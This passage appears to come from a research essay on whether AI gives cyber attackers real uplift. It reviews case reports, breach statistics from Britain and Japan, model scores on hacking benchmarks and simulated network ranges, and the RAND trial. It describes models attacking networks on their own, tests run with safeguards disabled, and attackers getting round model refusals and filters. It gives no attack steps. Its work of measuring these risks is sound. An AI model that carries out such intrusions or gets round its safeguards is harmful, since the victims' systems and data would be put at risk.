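Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, seemed to take a different view, telling Yahoo Finance after the theft that AI is "just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented the remark as blaming AI for the breach. But the quoted words are about hacking in general and could be true even if these thieves gained nothing from a model of their own. Roberts's article also treats AI mainly as a future danger, predicting that it will "soon" make such attacks more powerful.

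If Segal is right, the theft is a poor example of uplift, because the AI that mattered belonged to the victim. The more relevant comparison is between a company with a vulnerable AI tool and the same company without it. Thieves willing to prepare for months might have looked for another way in, such as a stolen password or another trusted program with the same access. The AI tool changed the result only if the alternatives would have failed, taken longer or led to a smaller theft.

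The case also shows that the size of a loss is a bad measure of how much AI helped. The attackers behind the largest theft in crypto history may have used very little AI, while GTG-50029 used AI throughout a campaign that took at most an estimated 26 gigabytes of data. Anthropic similarly notes that more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful, since several of the most serious compromises among its own cases came from operations in which a person directed every step.

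### Why more cases would not settle it

Case reports of AI-assisted attacks have no comparison group. More reports could show that these attacks are becoming more common or more automated, but not what each attacker would have done without AI.

Comparing an attacker's intrusions before and after it started using AI could help show what AI changed. If a group took two weeks over each intrusion in 2024 and two days in 2026, AI would be a reasonable explanation, though the group might also have hired better people or chosen easier victims. None of these reports includes such a comparison.

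The selection of cases makes the problem worse. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and criminals who used a model and achieved nothing rarely get a long report. Suppose 800 groups use AI, and one in a hundred would have carried out impressive attacks without it. An AI company could then publish eight impressive cases even if its model had helped nobody. AI almost certainly did help some of the attackers described here, but we can't tell how many by looking only at the most successful ones.

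The November case has a different selection problem. Google's researchers learned about the AI system because the operator had left a server exposed. More careful attackers may have similar or better systems that nobody has found.

The company reporting a case often also makes the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude. For example, if Claude did 85% of the work Anthropic knew about, and the group did additional work equal to half that total elsewhere without Claude, Claude's share of the whole operation would be 57% (0.85 ÷ 1.5).

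A model maker's interests could bias its report in either direction. A dramatic case can make the model look powerful and the maker look vigilant, but it can also bring lawsuits and regulation. Google has an additional interest because it sells security products. Evidence from organisations that sell neither models nor defences is therefore valuable. For example, according to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using an AI security-testing tool since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. The warning helps to confirm that criminals use such tools, but it does not show how much the tools improve their results.

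Anthropic and Google found less novelty in these attacks than their headlines suggest. Anthropic states that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, although two involved previously unknown flaws, which can be exploited with familiar techniques. Google reached much the same conclusion about the attacks it described in November. The companies' agreement that the methods were familiar is more credible because both could have attracted more attention by announcing a new kind of attack.

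## National and industry counts of attacks

An attacker who works faster can attack more victims in the same time, so if AI has sped up enough attackers, the total number of attacks should have risen. National and industry totals include ordinary victims who never appear in a case report, but they rarely record whether the attacker used AI.

There was little sign of such an effect in 2025. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report from the breach investigation firm Mandiant, did not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. It blamed most successful intrusions on basic human and technical failures. Verizon's finding that attackers mostly asked AI for help with familiar techniques fits this account. However, AI may still have contributed to intrusions that relied on basic failures, for example by helping an attacker find an unpatched server sooner. Both reports also mostly cover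 the period before several counts rose sharply in autumn 2026.

### The "marked rise" in Britain

On 24 November 2026 the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that let a model look for and exploit weaknesses. Their developers intended them for authorised security tests. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers tried all of a victim's internet-facing systems in quick succession, and the damage ranged from outages to break-ins. The NCSC said attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none were novel.

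The UK cyber agency uses "capability" in two ways in a statement quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. It says the tools the AI agents use "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already has, but it credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability" because they work quickly, search exhaustively, learn at once from failures and cost little to run. Most of these are gains in speed and scale. Learning from failures could be operational flexibility if the agent then does something a script would not have done.

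Neither CyberScoop nor Martin gives a figure for the rise, and its timing is a little puzzling. In late September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reported that on 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual report, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Yet three weeks later the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September.

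The agency may have needed time to recognise the pattern. But all three statements could also have been correct when they were made, because AI-assisted attacks can increase without any increase in attacks overall. Suppose a country has 1,000 attacks a month, and the number that use AI rises from 50 to 300 because attackers replace their old tools, while the total stays at 1,000. To show a gain in scale, the agency would need evidence that the total rose too.

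The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport, around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). That fits the NCSC's timing, but the warning also doesn't measure how many attacks there are.

### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The Commission's *Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access* (2026) counts the reports it received from April to mid-October.

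| Month (2026) | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and nine times the average for April to June. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, notes that the 2,094 reports since April were already well above the 1,256 for the whole previous financial year.

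These figures count reports, though, and one attack can produce many. If a contractor that handles a company's customer data is hacked, the contractor and the company may both report it. On 13 November an attack on a single Japanese information service led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed a report, that attack would have produced more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October. A private survey described in the same article found only 237 breaches in all of November, so it must count such events differently. The survey found fewer than ten breaches a month at business cloud services until the summer, but 52 in November. Attackers who target these services can affect many more companies without carrying out more attacks.

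The Commission's 7 October alert, *Responding to large-scale data leaks* (2026), may also have prompted some companies to check their systems and report break-ins. The table groups reports by when the Commission received them, so an October report can describe an older break-in. Daily figures would show whether the jump came before or after the alert.

Reporting habits are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The Commission received 22 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people in those 16 days, compared with 19 in the previous six months. A company might overlook a small leak until an alert prompts it to check, but a leak of that size is harder to miss. But some of the 22 reports may describe the same attack, and the figures are preliminary, with the number of people affected unknown in 197 of the October reports.

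The evidence that attacks increased is much stronger than the evidence that AI caused the increase. *Double Trouble* first describes many of the attacks as powered by AI, but later says that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve it, and gives no count of those that did. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office more cautiously described the use of AI to research and break into targets as a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *Similar cyberattacks may continue* (2026).

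News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests a more specific cause, which is that AI has helped foreign hackers target Japanese companies despite not reading Japanese. If so, AI may have given some attackers access to victims they could not have attacked before. But translation software was widely available long before 2026, so language alone doesn't easily explain a jump between September and October. Language also matters more for writing a fraudulent email than for exploiting an unpatched server. The explanation would be more plausible if attacks that require good Japanese rose faster than those that don't.

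### Security companies in "Black October"

Attacks also rose outside Japan. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) gives the results of a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to breaches, make technology or sell insurance. Most reported large increases in October. Compared with October 2025, incidents rose by 72% at Kroll, 60% at LevelBlue, 41% at Rapid7 and 27% at Booz Allen Hamilton. They tripled at Sygnia, an Israeli company, but were flat at Sophos and Huntress.

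Companies that hunt for hackers have different customers and count different things, so their figures can be expected to differ somewhat. GuidePoint Security's fivefold increase was in calls for help from regular customers, while Wiz's threefold increase was in requests to investigate suspected breaches. A worried customer may call about something that turns out to be harmless, particularly in a month when hacking is in the news.

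The shortage of investigators distorts the numbers too. On 29 October Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had turned away from January to June. Once a company is full, its incident count is limited by how many cases its staff can handle, and the true number of attacks could be much higher. Counting requests for help can overstate the number of attacks, because a victim who has to call four companies to find one with free staff adds four requests for a single breach.

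Rapid7's figures are the most useful for distinguishing new capability from gains in speed, scale or flexibility. Its lower-level intrusions were spiking, but severe incidents stayed level. That is roughly what we would expect if AI let attackers try many more easy targets without helping them much against difficult ones. It could also mean that defenders were stopping intrusions earlier. At Sophos, however, billable hours rose by 23% while the incident count didn't change, so its average case may have needed more work.

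These survey percentages cover breaches of every kind, whether or not the attackers used AI. The headline uses the term "AI-powered" because experts believe AI is behind the increase, and they may be right.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, published by the French technology site Clubic in November 2026.

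A steady percentage sounds reassuring, but 1.4% of a doubled total is twice as many exploited flaws. In round numbers:

- 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700.
- 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400.

If attackers had exploited 700 flaws in each year, the share would have fallen to 0.7%. VulnCheck's figures therefore imply that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled. That number may rise further, since attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws recorded in November. Better detection could explain part of the increase.

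This does not mean that attacks doubled, because a flaw that one attacker used once counts the same as a flaw that criminals used against thousands of companies. This may reconcile VulnCheck's numbers with the NCSC's remark in early November that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

The number of recorded flaws is an even weaker measure of what attackers are doing, because it largely reflects how hard defenders look for flaws. A flaw usually enters the public record after a researcher or software maker reports it, while attackers who find one have good reason to keep it secret. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said at its annual launch that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. The British government's own AI search of its networks found hundreds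 of possible security problems. Defenders' use of AI can double the number of known flaws in a year even if no attacker uses AI.

But when defenders find and patch a flaw, attackers can use the patch to build an exploit. Some of the increase in exploited flaws may therefore be a side effect of defenders' use of AI, even if the attackers used conventional tools.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

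A victim's records usually show the requests that reached its systems but not how the attacker decided to send them, so very fast or exhaustive searching could come from a model or an ordinary scanner. Investigators can be more confident when they recognise a particular framework's traces, but then their count depends on which frameworks they know. It will rise when they learn to recognise another, even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

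Several other changes also arrived at about the same time. The NCSC says that attackers combine the frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with access to commercial models that they buy from illegal resellers. The frameworks also automate conventional tools. Any of these could reduce the cost of an attack:

- A better model may succeed at more steps.
- A cheaper model, or stolen access to an expensive one, lets the attacker afford more attempts.
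- A convenient package of ordinary tools saves the attacker from having to set them up.

The last of these might have increased attacks even without a language model. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, says that many attackers do well enough with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If so, the frameworks and the price may matter more than recent model improvements. A national total cannot separate these causes, because each of them would raise it.

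### Patterns that would point to scale or new capability

More attacks of known kinds, mostly against poorly defended victims, would point to a gain in scale. Most of the autumn evidence fits this pattern. The NCSC says that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen, and Rapid7's count of severe cases did not increase. New kinds of attack would point to new capability, as would successful attacks on targets that previously withstood them, such as companies that install patches promptly and monitor their networks closely.

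However, more attacks of known kinds can also come from people who couldn't carry them out before. The NCSC's comparison is with a "typical" attacker, but a novice may have been unable to use the same tools without an agent. A national total would rise by 90 if ten experts each attacked ten victims instead of one, or if ninety novices each attacked their first victim. Researchers would need to count attackers as well as attacks to tell the difference. That is becoming harder because security companies have traditionally identified groups partly by the tools they reuse, and hackers increasingly build new software for each victim, according to analysts who spoke to CyberScoop.

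Success against a strong target can mislead in the other direction, by making a faster attacker look more capable. Suppose each attempt on a well-defended company has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working. An attacker with time for 100 attempts gets in about 10% of the time, and one with time for 3,000 gets in about 95% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The company would reasonably feel that its defences had stopped working, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. Researchers therefore need the success rate per attempt, but breach reports leave out most failed attempts.

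Counts over the next few years may also help show whether AI is giving attackers new capability. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming period to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that feeds such fires. If attackers are mainly using AI to exploit old, unrepaired weaknesses, breaches should become less common as organisations repair them. If breaches keep rising among organisations that have made those repairs, without a matching rise in attempts against them, new capability would become a much more likely explanation.

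## Tests of models on hacking challenges

In a test, unlike in a national count, the evaluator chooses the model, sets the target and records every attempt. But a test has no criminal, no victim and usually no defender. The score measures what a model can do under particular conditions, and it can change a great deal when those conditions change.

### How evaluators score a CTF

Evaluators usually score a model on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges by the share it solves. They must also decide how many attempts and how much computing to allow, what hints to give, and whether to leave the model's safeguards on.

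Some evaluators report how often a single attempt succeeds, while others count a challenge as solved if any of several attempts works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) averages single attempts, but OpenAI's CTF suite allowed 12 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A model with a 30% chance of success on each of 12 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of solving the challenge at least once (1 − 0.7¹²).

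A model's repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, four attempts would have raised the figure to about 96%, but it rose only to 68.7%. Some tasks were evidently beyond the model even with repeated attempts. The single-attempt rate matters more to an attacker if each failure risks alerting the victim. If the attacker can fail without consequences, the success rate over several attempts matters more.

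The computing budget is usually a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it compares them over time, but allows up to 50 million on harder challenges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the lower limit understates what recent models can do. AISI's simple scaffold also understates what they can do, and measuring how much a scaffold contributes requires a separate test.

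Hints can remove a whole stage of a hacking challenge. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known flaws, without giving the model the source code or a description of the flaws, so the model had to find a flaw before exploiting it. ExploitBench gives the model a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the model only has to exploit the flaw.

When a model is tested with its safeguards on, its score measures what an ordinary customer can get from it, which may be less than the model is able to do. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, allowed Amazon's model a single response to each of 40 public CTF challenges. On at least one challenge, content filters stopped the model before it finished. That counts as a failure, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the skill, and an attacker who got past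 the filters might have had more success.

### From Cybench to tests of real software flaws

Cybench, published in 2024, contains 40 professional-level challenges from four hacking competitions. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it by June 2026, scoring too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish it from a better model.

Other CTF scores rose just as quickly. OpenAI's models improved from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite CTF competitions, and it finished 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of human entrants. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of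 Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

By autumn 2026 the leading developers were moving away from conventional CTFs in their system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops the company's own CTF suite and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. Anthropic lists five capability tests for Claude Opus 5, none of them a conventional CTF suite. For its later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, it again highlights tests of finding and exploiting flaws in real software.

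Recent models still score differently on the newer tests. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, using OpenAI's scores, collected in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and an outside evaluator's results, published in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78.5% | 100% |
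| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 version | The same for recently disclosed flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws in many programs into working exploits | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, first attempt | Work out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack current software and hardware with no planted flaw | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out an attack with many stages | 27% | 59% |

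OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench may have been inflated by the model's exposure to old flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different published one. The company therefore built the second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the score fell to 39%. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder and the two scores may count partial progress differently. Even so, 39% is a better guide to how the model would do against a newly disclosed flaw.

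GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws could lead to a full exploit in the standard set-up. OpenAI used a slightly revised version, but if the same limit applies, the model has already achieved about two-thirds of the possible score.

### Attacks on simulated networks

CTF challenges mostly test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder has to connect many steps across several machines. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help.

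In March 2026 the NCSC reported that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, an attempt cost about £65 and no public model had finished the attack. Mythos Preview, announced that April, was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". All the results below come from tests that allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

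| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| Leading US models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed and the completion rate can give quite different impressions. In the seven attempts that Mythos Preview didn't finish, it completed about 18 of the 32 steps on average. That might be enough to steal one set of files, but not to control every machine. Small improvements also raise the completion rate sharply. If all the steps were equally difficult, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three attempts in ten, and a 98.4% chance to finish six.

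Ten attempts are too few to measure such rates well. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as wide as three successes against six would still occur about 37% of the time. However, the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had done that before, so the improvement was probably real. The first version got stuck on the office systems and never reached the industrial part.

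The models were still making progress when they reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better than the table suggests. Price also affects scale. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $10,000 would buy about 118 attempts with Opus 4.6 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, and thousands of attempts don't help if they all stop at the same obstacle.

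The designers of "The Last Ones" planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and its designers reviewed the network's security as a careful company might. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models with their safeguards disabled could find a way through this network.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the range to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's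 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

A set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The error makes it harder to say how the model would do against a real company with the same network design. It matters less for the comparison between models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed. Succeeding in all 12 attempts doesn't establish perfect reliability, since a model with a 78% success rate would do so about 5% of the time.

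### Kimi K3 and the effect of safeguards

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared it with the leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service.

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the leading US models. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while they reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench it produced no complete exploits for the 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20. It still scored 32% because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so a reader who saw only the score might well assume that it could exploit about a third of the flaws.

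For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, to reduce refusals and measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks.

The comparison therefore shows which models are more capable, but not which would help a given criminal more. If a closed model that completed 28.5 steps in the test refuses to attack a network, a criminal may get further with Kimi K3, which completed 17. For someone who can get around the safeguards, the closed model's advantage would be closer to the one in the test. To estimate uplift, we would need scores for the closed models as customers receive them, and a measure of how often attackers defeat the safeguards.

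Open-weight models also affect how long safeguards can keep a capability from attackers. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, a capability that only a restricted model had in December 2026 would be available without effective safeguards by mid-2027. But AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

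### How much human work a model can do

AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of its short, self-contained challenges and used experts' estimates for the others. It then uses a model's results to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, this length was 16 minutes.

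In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8 times at the slower rate and 5.9 times at the faster one. METR, a research non-profit, has found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, getting from 16 minutes to 8 hours would take almost two years. Mythos Preview came out about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and also the sixth after the evaluators removed the token limit.

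The longest of these tasks takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can't show how much longer a task would have to be before the newest models began to fail. With no token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate that length at all. Only six tasks cover the upper end of the scale, and few people have been timed on them.

The time people need to solve a challenge is also an imperfect guide to how hard it will be for a model. Irregular grouped its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones.

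These estimates are relevant to speed but don't directly measure it. A model that can do a task that takes an expert eight hours might itself take ten minutes or two days, and someone may have to set it up and check the result. Suppose an operator spends one hour on each attempt at "The Last Ones", and three attempts in ten succeed. Each success then takes about 3.3 hours of the operator's time, roughly a sixth of the 20 hours an expert would need. If six attempts in ten succeed, each success takes about 1.7 hours, roughly a twelfth of the expert's time, even if the model works no faster.

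### What the scores say about uplift

Someone has to know how to solve a conventional capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge before it can appear in a test. A model that solves one therefore shows that it can automate a skill some people already have. This can save an expert time or give a beginner a new ability, but it isn't a capability new to everyone.

A range with a planted route has a similar weakness when used to test flexibility. An engineer who knew the route through "The Last Ones" could write a script that completed all 32 steps every time, beating every model in the table. A model's advantage over the script is that it doesn't need to be given the route. Zero Energy is a better test because it had no planted route to script, but 12 attempts on one network are still little evidence of how well a model copes with different networks.

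Finding previously unknown flaws in real software is better evidence of new capability. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and its experts could supervise the work but not offer ideas. The model took 29 hours to find new flaws in the browser and build a working attack. The browser version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The model broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

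Irregular's results are more mixed. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system, but solved none of the seven hardest challenges and had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI describes the browser and operating system it tested as hardened, so the two accounts may seem to conflict. OpenAI let the model run up to 64 assisting agents at once. The different results could come from the budget, the targets or what each organisation means by "hardened". Neither organisation names all the products it tested.

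Zero-day discoveries also need to be compared with what earlier models and human experts could find. Recorded flaws at 21 major organisations rose sharply after Mythos Preview became available to some of them, but Epoch AI points out that spending on the search rose too. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it hadn't found entirely new classes of flaw. These results are stronger evidence that AI can give ordinary attackers an expert's ability than that it can exceed what experts can do.

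None of these ranges measures evasion gain, because nobody is defending them. Irregular has separate evasion tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. On Irregular's tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 85%. A model can evidently become much better at breaking in without becoming better at hiding, although this comparison covers only two models and includes no conventional evasion tools.

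For the reasons above, CTF success is clearly insufficient evidence that a model would help real attackers. Some developers look beyond their own scores, and Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), for example, lists an independent cyber evaluation by Irregular as well as the company's own assessment. The common view that CTF success is also necessary evidence is too strong for uplift in general, because a model that can't solve a single challenge might still help a criminal write convincing fraudulent emails. It is more reasonable for the narrower question of whether someone could hand a whole intrusion to a model.

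Benchmarks are more useful for answering that question than their critics sometimes acknowledge. If a model completes an attack without help, a person can delegate those steps without having the skills to carry them out. AISI concluded from its testing that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. This is a minimum for what an unskilled user could delegate under the test's conditions, and a better scaffold or a larger budget might raise it.

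Setting up the test did require some skill, however. AISI's staff gave the model its tools, its goal and a way into the network, and they could tell whether it had succeeded. A beginner would have to arrange all of that, get a model to do the work and notice when it falsely reported success. A test without human participants can't show how many beginners could do this.

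## Trials of people with and without AI

A randomised trial can compare people with and without AI, which malware samples, case reports and benchmarks do not. Researchers recruit volunteers, choose at random who may use AI, and set everyone the same tasks. Random assignment tends to make the groups similar in skill and motivation, so if one does much better, AI is the most likely reason. A trial therefore measures uplift, the improvement that AI provides, although the volunteers are not criminals and the researchers own the targets.

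### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned a trial of this kind from the non-profit research institute RAND, which published it on 28 May 2026. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on tasks involving networks, operating systems and software flaws. The tasks formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that took participants through a whole attack. Half the participants could use AI chatbots and the rest could not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

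On the easiest chain, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it. For technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, it was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND found that the gains in completion were generally not statistically significant, which means chance could plausibly produce gains that large even if AI had no effect.

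This is not evidence that AI had no effect. Suppose 15 of 40 novices with AI finish a trial, compared with 8 of 40 without it. The gain is 17.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gains reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about −2 to +37 points, so AI might have done nothing or nearly tripled the completion rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gain from the same starting point, researchers would need about 95 novices in each group, which is more people than took part in the whole RAND trial.

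The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. With 40 people in each of four groups, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of almost 30 points in either direction. RAND calls the evidence limited, but notes that other studies have also found that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers. An easy attack chain may also exaggerate that narrowing, because people who can finish it without AI have little left to gain.

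Nearly everyone fails the harder chains, so a trial can rule out a large gain there but not a small one. If none of 40 people finish, the true completion rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would be many people in a large population of would-be attackers.

Refusals probably reduced the gains. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested the models roughly as ordinary customers get them. Someone who knew how to avoid refusals might have gained more.

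### Help with starting and help with finishing

The gain for novices was largest on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. "Execution" uplift would help people throughout the chain.

Both kinds can produce the same completion rate. The table shows an invented chain of five questions in which a wrong answer ends the attempt.

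| | No AI | Onboarding help | Execution help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the first question | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Chance of passing each of the four later questions | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Chance of finishing the chain | 16% | 29% | 29% |

(To keep the difference clear, the execution help in this example starts after the first question.)

Researchers who recorded only the last row could not tell onboarding help from execution help. The difference matters because onboarding help mainly increases the number of people who can begin an attack, while execution help is also useful to professional attackers. Motivation may matter less outside the laboratory, since a criminal who expects to be paid for stolen data already has a reason to keep going.

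Results on the later questions also need careful interpretation. If AI gets weaker participants past the first question, those who reach the second with AI will be less skilled on average than those who reach it without AI. This difference in skill could hide real execution uplift.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a University of Klagenfurt study of onboarding, followed one student with about six years' experience in IT but none in hacking. The student was also one of the paper's two authors. With an AI agent, the student solved four of five challenges from an Austrian competition, but had not solved the fifth after ten hours and 20 different approaches.

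The study cannot reliably estimate uplift because it followed only one student and had no similar novice working without AI. Its 29 survey respondents had attempted the original competition, and most rated themselves above beginner level. But the student kept detailed logs and reflections, which would be hard to collect in a larger trial. In them, the student describes not knowing "how and where to start" as the main obstacle, and says the agent helped mainly by laying out possible approaches and breaking them into steps. This is a plausible explanation of the pattern in the RAND trial.

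### Novices with model-written code

Counting the steps people complete can reveal gains that counting only those who finish would miss. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, applies this method to "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who take whatever opportunities they find. Much of the paper is a benchmark of model output, in which ten models wrote code for eight attack tasks simple enough for a novice, each divided into steps. Most of the models produced complete code.

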